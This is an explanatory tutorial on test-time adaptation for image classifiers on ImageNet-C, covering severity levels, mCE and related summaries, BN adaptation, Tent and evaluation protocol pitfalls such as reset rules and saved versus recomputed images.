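# Test-time adaptation on ImageNet-C: how to measure and read accuracy gains across severity levels

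## Image corruptions, distribution shift and adaptation at test time

Test-time adaptation (TTA) techniques change a trained model while it is in use, with no new information except the unlabelled inputs it is already processing. The aim is to recover the accuracy a model loses when those inputs stop resembling its training data. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and the usual test is ImageNet-C, a set of artificially damaged photographs. Xiao and Snoek (2024) review more than 400 papers in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* and date the current line of work to around 2020.

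### A classifier and one noisy photograph

An image classifier takes an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. ImageNet, the standard large dataset for this task, has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million labelled training images. The class with the highest probability is the top-1 prediction. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which that prediction matches the label, and top-1 error is the remaining share, so 76% accuracy is equivalent to 24% error.

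Adding a small random number from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to every pixel value of a photograph makes it grainy, as if it had been taken in a dim room. A person would still recognise a frog in the noisy photograph at once, but a classifier that labelled the original correctly may well get it wrong. In an example from *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021), medium-strength Gaussian noise sharply reduced both the accuracy and the confidence of a classifier, even though its training had included heavily distorted images.

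Distribution shift occurs when the joint distribution p(x, y) of images x and labels y in use differs from the one in training. Noise causes one kind, covariate shift, in which the distribution of images p(x) changes but p(y | x), the probability of a label given an image, stays the same. For example, a grainy photograph of a frog still has the label "frog". In label shift, the mix of classes changes but the images within each class do not. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, give the example of a medical classifier trained on a balanced mix of healthy and diseased patients, then used in a region where the disease is common. ImageNet-C tests covariate shift, since it applies every kind of corruption to the same photographs and keeps their labels. An evaluator can still introduce label shift by accident, for instance by feeding the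 images in class order.

### ImageNet-C and its smaller relatives

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruption algorithms from four families to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

| Family | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | low light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors |
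| Blur | defocus, glass, motion, zoom | poor focus, frosted windows, a fast-moving camera, a camera rushing toward the object |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | snowfall, ice on the lens, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | contrast, elastic, pixelate, JPEG | lighting conditions, local stretching, enlarged low-resolution images, lossy compression |

Each corruption comes at five preset strengths, called severity levels. Fifteen corruptions at five levels make 75 conditions, and each condition contains all 50,000 photographs, for a total of 3.75 million images. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the damage as ranging from negligible to "pulverizing". Some of the most damaged images may no longer hold enough detail for anyone to name the object, and adaptation cannot restore that detail.

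Where possible, ImageNet-C includes variation within a severity level, so that each image has its own fog cloud, for example. The images are stored as lightly compressed JPEGs, so they also have slight compression damage. Anyone who regenerates the corruptions in code without this compression is testing on slightly different images. The 15 corruptions are for testing only, and there are four others for tuning, one per family: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturate.

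How much accuracy does the damage cost? The usual source model, meaning the trained classifier before any adaptation, is ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers. Hendrycks and Dietterich give it an error of 23.9% on clean images, which is 76.1% accuracy. Over all 75 conditions its accuracy is 39.2%, according to Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*. On the 15 conditions at level 5 alone it is 18.0%, as Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, report. Both of the last two figures are "ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C", so a starting accuracy means little until one knows which levels went into it. (The benchmark's own summary score, the mean corruption error, is a ratio to an older network's errors and is a different quantity again.)

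CIFAR-10-C applies the same 15 corruptions and five severity levels to the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 10,000 small images in ten classes. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet have similar corrupted versions. These datasets are small enough to run in full. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, and their unadapted network still classified 56.5% of images correctly at level 5. The task is easier with ten classes than with 1,000, so a gain in percentage points on CIFAR-10-C is a poor guide to the gain on ImageNet-C.

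Many studies that use ImageNet-C run only part of it. *Not Every Correction Helps* (2026) uses severity level 5 and a fixed set of 5,000 images per corruption, for a total of 75,000 images, or 2% of the full benchmark. This saves a lot of computation, but it also gives a method fewer images over which to adapt or go wrong.

### Why stored statistics fit corrupted images badly

Inside a convolutional network, each layer turns its input into a set of channels. A channel is a grid of numbers that gives the strength of one pattern, such as a fine edge, at every position in the image. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that keeps these numbers on a steady scale. For each channel, the batch normalization (BN) layer subtracts the mean μ, divides by the standard deviation σ, multiplies by a scale γ and adds a shift β:

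y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Training sets γ and β by gradient descent, like the network's other weights. During training, the layer computes the mean and variance from each batch, over all images and all positions in the grid. After training, Ioffe and Szegedy replace them with fixed estimates for the whole training set, so that the prediction for an image depends only on that image.

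Those fixed values no longer fit when the image is noisy. Grain adds fine variation all over the frog, so a channel that responds to fine edges produces larger and more scattered numbers. Suppose its mean was 0.2 and its standard deviation 0.5 on the training images, and noise moves them to 0.8 and 1.0. With the stored statistics, the normalized values have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2, while the later layers were trained on values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mismatch affects every layer that follows. If the layer instead computes its mean and variance from the noisy images, the mean and standard deviation of the normalized values return to 0 and 1.

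In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) looked for this effect directly by plotting the outputs of BN layers in a small network on CIFAR-10-C. They found values well outside the range seen on the training data. Normalizing with statistics from the test batch brought the outputs much closer to their original distributions. On ImageNet-C, Schneider and colleagues recomputed the BN statistics from all 50,000 images of each condition, without changing any weights, and raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%. This procedure, called BN adaptation, needs neither labels nor gradient steps.

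The gain of 11.5 percentage points recovers a little under a third of the 36.9 points lost to the corruptions, so a wrong mean and variance explain a good part of the loss, but far from all of it. New statistics cannot restore detail that noise has obscured, and the remaining weights are still suited to clean images. Using batch statistics also makes the prediction for the frog depend on which other images share its batch. The method works only on networks with BN layers, which most vision transformers, the other common family of classifiers, do not have.

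### What counts as test-time adaptation

Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C for fixed networks that classify each image independently. Schneider and colleagues argue that this is too strict for many uses. For example, dirt on a factory camera affects thousands of pictures in a row, and a model could use the earlier ones to handle the later ones. They proposed reporting scores for adapted models alongside the original scores. Adapted models use more information than fixed ones, so a fair table lists the two separately.

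Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, gave the strict definition that most later work follows, under the name "fully test-time adaptation". The method may use the trained model and the unlabelled test images. It has no training data, no labels and no influence over how the training went. One reason for such strictness is that people often publish a model without its data, for privacy, bandwidth or profit. Three other ways of dealing with the noisy frog fall outside the definition:

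- **Training on augmented data.** The developer distorts the training images so that the classifier becomes robust in advance, and the classifier then stays fixed. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this requires control of the training process and makes no use of the test images. It combines well with TTA, because a more robust classifier can itself be the source model.
- **Domain adaptation.** Here training uses labelled source images and unlabelled target images together. For the frog, that would mean having ImageNet at hand along with a supply of noisy pictures before the classifier goes into use.
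- **Test-time training.** Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, alter the training first. Their network has a second output, which predicts whether an image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and it trains on both tasks at once. When the noisy frog arrives, nobody knows its label, but the method can turn the picture itself and so knows the angle. Ten gradient steps on the rotation task adjust the layers that the two tasks share, and then the network predicts the class.

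Sun and colleagues found that adding the rotation task to training lowered the error on clean CIFAR-10 images from 8.9% to 8.1% before any adaptation took place. Comparing a network adapted by test-time training with an ordinary classifier would therefore mix the effect of joint training with the effect of adaptation. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by also reporting results for the jointly trained network with its weights fixed, which is the right source model for their method.

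Surveys also disagree about whether TTA includes methods that go through the whole test set, perhaps several times, before giving any final predictions. Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, count these methods as TTA, while Xiao and Snoek treat them as a separate field, source-free domain adaptation. Updating on the test images before predicting can lower the error. Tent, which adjusts γ and β by gradient steps, had an ImageNet-C error of 44.0% when it predicted images as they came in, and 42.3% when it updated on the test images first.

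### Three ways of running it

A method that keeps updating a model's weights at test time needs a rule for resetting them to the source model's weights. Three such rules are common.

| Reset | Images between resets on full ImageNet-C | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
| After every batch | one batch, sometimes a single image | episodic, test-time batch adaptation |
| After every condition | 50,000 | episodic, online |
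| Never | 750,000, if the 15 level-5 conditions run in sequence | continual, sometimes online |

When the model is reset for each batch, the method adapts it to the batch that contains the frog, makes predictions, and then discards the changes, so neither useful nor harmful changes can accumulate across batches.

With a fresh start per condition, the model keeps adapting across all the images in one condition, such as Gaussian noise at level 3, and the evaluator reloads the source model before level 4. Press and colleagues describe this as the normal procedure on ImageNet-C. The length of the run affects the score, because the average includes the first images, which the model classifies after hardly any adaptation. When Sun and colleagues let their method keep its updates, accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images had risen markedly after 10,000 images and was still rising near the 50,000th.

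The no-restart rule comes from *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022). Its motivating example is a car that drives from sun into rain or out of a tunnel, where the model gets no signal that conditions have changed. This setting is the hardest of the three for methods that learn from their own predictions, because an early mistake can lead to later ones. Press and colleagues found that Tent ended up with a lower average accuracy than the source model on the joined level-5 stream.

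The word "episodic" causes confusion because its meaning varies between papers. Zhang and colleagues use it for a reset after each batch, and *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026) uses it for adaptation to one image at a time. In *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (2023), *Tempora* (2026) and *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026), it means a reset between corruptions. Guha Majumdar and Saha describe their runs as having "no episodic reset", although they load a fresh source model for every condition. The only safe way to tell when a model is reset is to find where the protocol or code restores the source weights.

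Before testing, an evaluator therefore has to choose the source model, the other baselines, the severity levels, the size and class mix of the batches, the length of the stream and its resets, and the data for tuning. A reader needs to know all of these choices.

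## What a severity level is and how errors are averaged

Each corruption has its own list of five severity levels, which are preset strengths in units specific to that corruption. The levels are not matched in strength across corruptions, so level 3 of one is not equivalent to level 3 of another.

### The settings behind the five levels

The table shows some of the lists from YAMLE, a Python library with an adapted copy of the benchmark's code. The adaptation changed the motion blur and the handling of image sizes, so ensuring an exact match requires checking the values against the original repository. Noise and brightness use a pixel scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

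| Corruption | What the setting controls | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C | standard deviation of the noise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Gaussian noise, CIFAR-10-C | standard deviation of the noise | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Brightness, ImageNet-C | amount of added brightness | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Contrast, ImageNet-C | share of the contrast that remains | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
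| JPEG, ImageNet-C | quality setting (lower is worse) | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Fog, ImageNet-C | amount of fog | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Fog, ImageNet-C | smoothness of the fog | 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

For Gaussian noise on ImageNet-C, each step up in level multiplies the standard deviation of the noise by about 1.5 (the ratios are 1.50, 1.50, 1.44 and 1.46), so it is 4.75 times as large at level 5 as at level 1. The code then clips pixel values to the range 0 to 1. In a mid-grey part of the frog photograph, clipping changes almost no values at level 1, but at level 5 it sets about 19% of them to exactly 0 or 1.

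The CIFAR-10-C list covers a narrower range, and its steps shrink from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 1.1. Its level 5 puts less noise on each pixel (0.10) than level 2 of ImageNet-C does (0.12). However, a CIFAR-10 image is only 32 pixels wide, while the usual ImageNet input is 224 pixels wide, so which dataset is noisier depends on whether one compares single pixels or equal fractions of the image. If one shrinks a noisy ImageNet picture to 32 by 32 by averaging blocks of 7 by 7 pixels, the noise within each block partly cancels, and its standard deviation falls by a factor of 7, the square root of 49. Ignoring the cut-off, level 5 noise in ImageNet-C drops from 0.38 to about 0.054, which lies between levels 1 and 2 of CIFAR-10-C.

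Brightness is the only corruption in the table whose setting changes by equal steps on ImageNet-C, but its effect on the image is still uneven. A pixel with a brightness of 0.6 reaches the maximum at level 4, so level 5 can't make it any brighter. The contrast setting multiplies each pixel's distance from the image's average colour. It falls by 0.1 per level at first, then halves at the last step. At level 5, a colour channel that used all 256 values has only about 13 left.

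On ImageNet-C, JPEG quality falls by 7, 3, 5 and 3 units from one severity level to the next. On CIFAR-10-C it falls from 80 to 40, so the most severe level there has a higher quality setting than the mildest level on ImageNet-C. Fog has two settings, amount and texture. Between levels 3 and 4, the amount stays the same and only the texture becomes rougher.

For some corruptions, the type of distortion changes with the level. Elastic transformation stretches the whole picture at levels 1 and 2, moving its reference points by up to 10% of the image width at level 1 and 20% at level 2. From level 3 on, that figure is 2%, and most of the damage comes from fine ripples. Saturate, one of the four held-out corruptions, removes most of the colour at levels 1 and 2 but exaggerates it at levels 3 to 5. When a method is tuned on saturate, its results plotted against the level may therefore not form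 a smooth curve.

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) measured how far such corruptions move an image from the original, using three standard measures. PSNR depends on the squared pixel differences, SSIM compares local structure, and LPIPS compares a neural network's responses to the images. The native levels were unevenly spaced on these measures, and for some corruptions the measured damage did not rise steadily with the level.

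Differences between corruptions are larger still. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) tested a method that returns a set of possible classes for each image, and counted how often the set contained the right one. At level 5, it did for 74.6% of images under brightness and 5.3% under contrast. Even at level 3, the rate under contrast was 60.0%, lower than under brightness at level 5. These rates are not accuracies, but they show that difficulty at a given level depends heavily on the corruption.

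### Corruption error and mCE

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a single score for each classifier, and they did not want the hardest corruptions to dominate it. They therefore compare every error with that of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012 that gets 43.5% of clean ImageNet images wrong. Let E(s, c) be a classifier's top-1 error under corruption c at level s, and let A(s, c) be AlexNet's error in the same condition. The corruption error (CE) is

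CE(c) = [E(1, c) + E(2, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + A(2, c) + … + A(5, c)]

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE values. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

An example with two corruptions shows the effect of dividing by AlexNet's summed errors. AlexNet's mean error over the five levels is 56.5% for brightness and 92.3% for impulse noise, so its errors sum to 282.5 and 461.5. The classifier's errors below are invented, but their means match ResNet-50's.

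| Corruption | Errors at levels 1 to 5 (%) | Sum | AlexNet's sum | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 26, 28, 31, 36, 40 | 161 | 282.5 | 57.0% |
| Impulse noise | 58, 67, 75, 89, 94 | 383 | 461.5 | 83.0% |

The classifier gets 54.4% of these images wrong, and its mCE over the two corruptions is 70.0%. Suppose adaptation method A lowers the brightness error rate by 5 percentage points at every severity level, and method B lowers the impulse noise error rate by 7 points at every level. Method B then has the lower overall error (50.9% against 51.9%), but method A has the lower mCE (65.6% against 66.2%). A one-point reduction on brightness lowers mCE more because mCE divides by AlexNet's error, which is lower on brightness than on impulse noise.

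An mCE therefore differs from the percentage of images a model gets wrong. ResNet-50, for example, has an mCE of 76.7% but gets 60.8% of the images wrong. An mCE can also exceed 100%. SqueezeNet, a small network, has an mCE of 104.4% because it makes more errors than AlexNet on most corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any reference would do, even one that is always wrong. With that reference, every denominator would be 100% and the mCE would equal the ordinary mean error.

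AlexNet's mean error over all 75 conditions is about 79%, so as a rule of thumb, a gain of one percentage point in mean accuracy lowers the mCE by about 1.27 points if the gain is spread fairly evenly over the corruptions. Results from Schneider and colleagues fit this closely. BN adaptation raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 by 11.5 points and lowered its mCE by 14.5. For a more robust ResNet-50, trained with two kinds of data augmentation, accuracy rose by 6.4 points and mCE fell by 8.2. Reading a fall in mCE as a gain in accuracy therefore overstates the gain by roughly a quarter.

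The published AlexNet errors are averages over all five severity levels, so normalizing a level 5 result requires AlexNet's errors at level 5 instead. ResNet-50's mean error at level 5 is 82.0%. Dividing that by AlexNet's five-level average would give a score of about 104%, which would wrongly suggest that ResNet-50 is worse than AlexNet.

### Relative mCE

A classifier can get a low mCE simply by being good at clean images. To see how much it loses under corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which subtracts the clean error at each level:

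Relative CE(c) = Σ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σ [A(s, c) − A(clean)]

Both sums run over the five levels, and the average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE. The original paper omits the square brackets, so its formula could be read as subtracting the clean error only once, but the published results show that it is subtracted at every level. Under JPEG compression, ResNet-50 has a mean error of about 46.7% and a clean error of 23.9%, while AlexNet has 60.7% and 43.5%. Subtracting at every level gives 22.8 / 17.2, or about 133%, which matches the published 132% up to rounding, whereas subtracting once would give 81%.

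ResNet-50's relative mCE is 105.0%, so by this measure it loses slightly more accuracy than AlexNet when images are corrupted, although it makes far fewer mistakes in total. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the progress in mCE from AlexNet to ResNet came from better accuracy in general. Clean error and the two corruption scores can rank models differently. DenseNet-121 has a higher clean error (25.6%) than ResNet-50, but a lower mCE (73.4%) and relative mCE (92.8%).

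The relative score gives even more weight to the easy corruptions. AlexNet loses 13.0 points under brightness but 48.8 under impulse noise, so a point on brightness counts almost four times as much as a point on impulse noise.

Test-time adaptation can also change the error on clean images, which complicates relative mCE. If an evaluator subtracts the adapted model's clean error, a method that damages clean accuracy gets a better relative mCE for the same errors on corrupted images. Evaluators can avoid this by always subtracting the source model's clean error, and can show any damage by reporting the adapted model's clean accuracy separately.

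### Three summaries of the same classifier

Most papers on test-time adaptation report plain accuracy or error, and many use only level 5. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), for example, used only level 5 on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, and cites earlier work as its reason for doing so on the CIFAR datasets. Using one level cuts the ImageNet-C run to a fifth of its full size. The table compares the three usual summaries for ResNet-50 before and after BN adaptation. The results in the first two rows are from Schneider and colleagues, and those in the last are from Press and colleagues.

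| Summary | Source model | After BN adaptation | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| mCE | 76.7% | 62.2% | 14.5 |
| Mean error, all five levels | 60.8% | 49.3% | 11.5 |
| Mean error, level 5 only | 82.0% | 68.5% | 13.5 |

The level 5 result comes from batches of 64 images, while the other two come from statistics over all 50,000 images of a condition, so the last row is not perfectly comparable. Still, the same procedure on the same network gives headline figures from 11.5 to 14.5. The relative reduction is 19% in each of the first two rows and 16% in the level 5 row.

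The best summary depends on the question. The mean error over the five levels is the easiest to interpret because it is the share of wrong answers when all 75 conditions are equally common. The mCE allows comparison with older work on robust training, much of which reports only mCE. Error at level 5 alone shows how a method performs under heavy damage, but not under mild damage, where there is less to gain.

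All three summaries also depend on an assumption about how common each corruption is. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average over corruptions at their real-world frequency, but they give all 15 the same weight, so noise makes up a fifth of the score and blur more than a quarter. Those weights may not suit a camera in a dim warehouse, where images can be noisy all day but never contain snow. If evaluators publish the error for each of the 75 conditions, readers can compute any of the three summaries or apply their own weights.

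### Putting levels on a common scale

Matching corruptions on a measurable property of the image, such as contrast, may not make their severity levels equally hard. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of person detection in aerial photographs, includes smoke and dust hazes that have nearly the same contrast at each level. At level 3, a detector still found 39.1% of the people under the smoke haze but only 5.8% under the dust haze. Two other approaches measure the corruptions with a classifier instead.

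**Matching accuracy.** Press and colleagues built the Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC) benchmark, a long stream in which one corruption gradually turns into another while the difficulty stays roughly constant. They first interpolated the ImageNet-C settings so that strength runs from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25, which gives 21 strengths. Each image gets two corruptions in sequence, each with its own strength. The 15 corruptions form 210 ordered pairs, and each pair has 441 combinations of strengths, for a total of 92,610 combinations. Press and colleagues applied each one to the same 5,000 ImageNet validation images and recorded the accuracy of a fixed ResNet-50, which took more than 463 million classifications.

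They used this table to build streams with target accuracies of 34%, 17% and 2%, called CCC-Easy, CCC-Medium and CCC-Hard. For example, a stretch of CCC-Medium that goes from Gaussian noise to motion blur starts with noise alone, at the strength that brings ResNet-50's accuracy closest to 17%. At each step the generator either removes a quarter-level of noise or adds a quarter-level of blur, whichever keeps accuracy closer to the target, until only blur remains. Each step lasts for 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images. On the finished streams ResNet-50 scored 34.1%, 17.3% and 1.5%, which is close to the targets except on CCC-Hard, where accuracy is a quarter below the target.

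The constant difficulty makes it easier to tell whether a fall in accuracy comes from the method or from harder images. But that difficulty is measured with one network, ResNet-50. A vision transformer without adaptation scored 42.0% on CCC-Medium, so "medium" does not mean the same difficulty for every network. Press and colleagues found that the transformers' accuracy also stayed stable along the stream, but a network trained on noisy images would probably find the noisy stretches easier than the blurred ones. Even when ResNet-50 scores 17% under two conditions, adaptation may recover more of the lost accuracy in one than in the other.

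**Measuring the shift inside the network.** Schneider and colleagues instead compared the BN statistics stored in training with the ones they computed on the corrupted images. For this they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become another. They treated each channel as a normal distribution. If a channel has mean μₛ and standard deviation σₛ on the training images, and μₜ and σₜ on the corrupted ones, the squared distance is

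W² = [(μₜ − μₛ)² + (σₜ − σₛ)²] / σₛ²

Dividing by σₛ² keeps channels with large values from dominating the distance. In the earlier example, the channel's mean rose from 0.2 to 0.8 and its standard deviation from 0.5 to 1.0. Its squared distance is (0.36 + 0.25) / 0.25 = 2.44, so the distance is about 1.56. Schneider and colleagues combined the channels within each layer and averaged over the layers of a ResNet-50.

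Within a family of corruptions, the top-1 error rose almost linearly with this distance. The linear fit was tested by fitting a line to the five levels of a family's held-out corruption, such as speckle noise, and using it to predict the errors for the family's other corruptions.

| Family | Extra error per unit of distance (points) | Average miss, source model (points) | Average miss, after BN adaptation (points) |
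|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 24.7 | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| Blur | 37.6 | 11.0 | 5.7 |
| Weather | 25.8 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
| Digital | 37.2 | 7.0 | 4.1 |

The predictions missed by 6 to 11 points on average, which is too much for them to replace a labelled test. For the source model, the average prediction was too low in all four families. The slopes also differ, so the same distance corresponds to different errors across families. At a distance of 2, the fitted lines give an error of 51% for noise and 74% for blur. The measure needs no labels for the new condition, but it needs errors measured on labelled data to fit the line, enough images to estimate the statistics, and a network with BN layers. It also ignores correlations between channels.

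The distance still predicted the errors that remained after BN adaptation, even though BN adaptation had already replaced the statistics that the distance compares. A large shift in the mean and variance therefore seems to go along with other kinds of damage.

### Human accuracy as a reference

A score for people at each level would also help, by showing how much of the error a better classifier could remove. Two experiments come close to providing one. For *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark with distortions aimed at models trained on web-scale data, 19 people in a laboratory sorted distorted images into 16 classes, with 2.5 seconds to look at each image. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) collected about 70,000 answers from 7,718 people online, who also sorted corrupted images into 16 classes but saw each one for only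 200 milliseconds.

Neither design gives a human ceiling for ImageNet-C, so there is no human figure to compare with ResNet-50's error of 82.0% at level 5. Telling a dog from a boat through heavy noise is much easier than choosing among 1,000 classes that include many breeds of dog. The second experiment mapped the networks' 1,000 classes onto the same 16, which made the comparison fair but tested something different from ImageNet-C.

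### Saved files and recomputed images

The final source of variation is the images themselves. An evaluator can download the official, lightly compressed files or run the corruption code on clean images and pass the output straight to the classifier. The second option saves disk space and allows corruption strengths between the five levels, but it can give very different results.

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested both options with Inception v3, another convolutional network. They trained one copy normally and another on images with added Gaussian noise. The table shows accuracy under Gaussian noise, averaged over the five severity levels.

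| Training | Recomputed in memory | Saved files |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| With Gaussian noise | 67.5% | 40.3% |
| Gain from noise training | 27.2 points | 3.7 points |

Most of the apparent benefit of noise training disappears on the saved files. At level 5, the noise-trained network's accuracy fell from 57% to 10%. Ford and colleagues attribute the drop to compression artefacts that a person can hardly see. JPEG compression rounds off fine detail in small blocks, so the noise in the saved files no longer quite matches the pattern the network learned to ignore.

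These networks did not adapt, so the experiment does not show how much the choice between saved files and recomputed images changes a gain from test-time adaptation. It does show that a source model's accuracy on saved files is not a valid baseline for an adapted model's accuracy on recomputed images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) lists the "in memory" and "on disk" versions as separate corruptions for this reason.

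The benchmark's README (copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*) strongly recommends using the saved files because they make the evaluation deterministic and consistent. Recomputing the images adds new random noise, and the results depend on the installed software. Ford and colleagues could not recompute motion blur, snow or frost because they had trouble installing the required libraries. If recomputing is unavoidable, *AegisBench* offers a good way to control the randomness. It derives the random seed from the image's identifier, the corruption, the level and a global seed, so anyone can regenerate exactly the same images.

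CIFAR-10-C stores its images as plain arrays of numbers, so it does not have the compression problem, but it is easy to load the wrong severity level. According to the dataset's page, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), each corruption's file holds all five levels in order, with level 1 in the first 10,000 images and level 5 in the last 10,000. Code that loads the first 10,000 images and labels the result "level 5" will run without an error and overstate the accuracy at level 5.

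## How the main methods change the classifier, and which baselines to run

*Tempora* sorts test-time adaptation methods by whether they modify the input image, the activations inside the network, the output probabilities or the network's parameters. Most methods modify the parameters, and many of these build on two simple procedures, BN adaptation and Tent. A new method's gain over the source model may therefore come mostly from a part it shares with older methods, so evaluations need baselines to measure how much the new part adds.

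### New statistics: BN adaptation

In BN adaptation, each BN layer takes its mean and variance from the test images. In a batch of N images, a channel whose grid has height H and width W holds N·H·W numbers, so the two statistics are

μ = (1 / NHW) · Σ x and σ² = (1 / NHW) · Σ (x − μ)²

with both sums over all of those numbers. The calculation happens in an ordinary forward pass. The first BN layer normalizes the noisy frog along with the rest of its batch, and the second layer then computes its statistics on values that the first has already corrected. Nado and colleagues describe the procedure as a one-line change to the code.

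Deeper layers have much less data behind each estimate. In ResNet-50, the first BN layer has a 112 by 112 grid, so a batch of 64 images provides about 800,000 values per channel. The last layers have a 7 by 7 grid, which provides only 3,136 values per channel, and the 49 from any one image tend to be similar. The estimates are therefore noisiest near the output. Schneider and colleagues also tried blending the new statistics with the stored ones to steady the estimates in small batches.

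If a method computes statistics separately for each batch, it carries nothing over to the next one. Errors therefore can't build up, but accuracy on a corruption such as Gaussian noise also doesn't improve as the method processes more batches of it.

### Learning from confidence: Tent

Tent starts with BN adaptation and adds a gradient step on γ and β. Without labels it cannot reduce the classification error directly, so it reduces the entropy of the predictions instead. If p_c is the probability that the classifier gives to class c, the entropy is

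H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

If the classifier gives the frog photograph a probability of 0.9 for "tree frog" and 0.1 for "tailed frog", the entropy is about 0.33. If it gives 0.05 to each of 20 classes, the entropy is ln 20, or about 3.00. With 1,000 classes, the entropy ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to ln 1000, or about 6.91, when all classes are equally likely.

For each batch, Tent carries out these steps:

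1. Run the batch through the network with BN statistics from the batch itself, and output the predictions.
2. Compute the mean entropy of those predictions.
3. Compute its gradient with respect to γ and β in every BN layer.
4. Move both a small step in the direction that lowers the entropy: γ ← γ − η · ∂H/∂γ and β ← β − η · ∂H/∂β.

On ImageNet, Tent uses a learning rate η of 0.00025 and batches of 64. In ResNet-50, it updates only the normalization layers' scales and shifts, which make up about 53,000 of the model's 25.6 million parameters. When Wang and colleagues let Tent update every parameter, it never improved on the source model.

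Wang and colleagues argue that a more confident network should be more accurate because low-entropy predictions are more often correct and heavier corruption raises both entropy and loss. Over the 75 conditions of CIFAR-100-C, Tent lowered both entropy and loss in most cases, but the rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22. A fall in entropy during a run is therefore weak evidence that accuracy has risen.

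For a single image, the network can trivially minimize the objective by putting all the probability on the class it already predicts, which brings the entropy to 0 whether or not that class is right. If it predicts that a noisy frog is slightly more likely to be a lizard, Tent would push the lizard probability to 1. A batch makes this harder because all its images share the same γ and β, so a change has to raise confidence on many different images at once. A trivial solution still exists, though, because the entropy is also 0 when the network assigns every image to the same class with probability 1.

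Tent also changes the network's features differently from BN adaptation. Wang and colleagues compared features on noisy CIFAR-100-C images with features on the clean images. BN adaptation moved the noisy-image features closer to the clean ones, while Tent moved them further from the clean ones but closer to the features of a network trained on the noisy images with their correct labels.

### When a prediction counts

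Tent updates the model after predicting each batch, so an update can only help later batches. This order is called online scoring. One condition of ImageNet-C has 782 batches of 64 images (the last is smaller). The first batch gets exactly the predictions that BN adaptation would give, and the last update never affects a score. Two other orders are also common, and the choice of order can change a result even if the method stays the same.

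| What happens before a prediction counts | Examples |
|---|---|
| Updates on earlier batches only | online Tent, EATA, SAR |
| An update on the same batch or image | MEMO, Tent with a reset after every batch |
| Updates on the whole test set | offline Tent |

If the evaluator resets Tent after every batch, the prediction has to come after the update, which requires a second forward pass. Otherwise the reset would discard each update before it affected any prediction, and the result would be identical to BN adaptation.

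BN adaptation has the same ambiguity. It can use statistics from the current batch or collect them over all 50,000 images before predicting anything, as in the "full adaptation" results from Schneider and colleagues. The second version works for an archive of photographs but not for a camera that has to respond immediately.

Offline scoring lowers Tent's average ImageNet-C error by 1.7 percentage points, from 44.0% online to 42.3%. Both figures are averages over all 75 conditions with ResNet-50, for which BN adaptation had an error of 49.9%. Offline scoring probably helps because every image is scored after all the updates, not because the network has learned those particular images. On CIFAR-100-C, Wang and colleagues adapted on a separate set of corrupted images of the same size as the test set, and the error changed by less than 0.1 points.

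The choice also affects relative gains. Wang and colleagues describe Tent as an 18% relative improvement over BN adaptation. Relative error reduction, the fall in error divided by BN adaptation's error, is 5.9 / 49.9 = 11.8% online and 7.6 / 49.9 = 15.2% offline. Getting 18% requires dividing the offline fall by Tent's own error instead (7.6 / 42.3).

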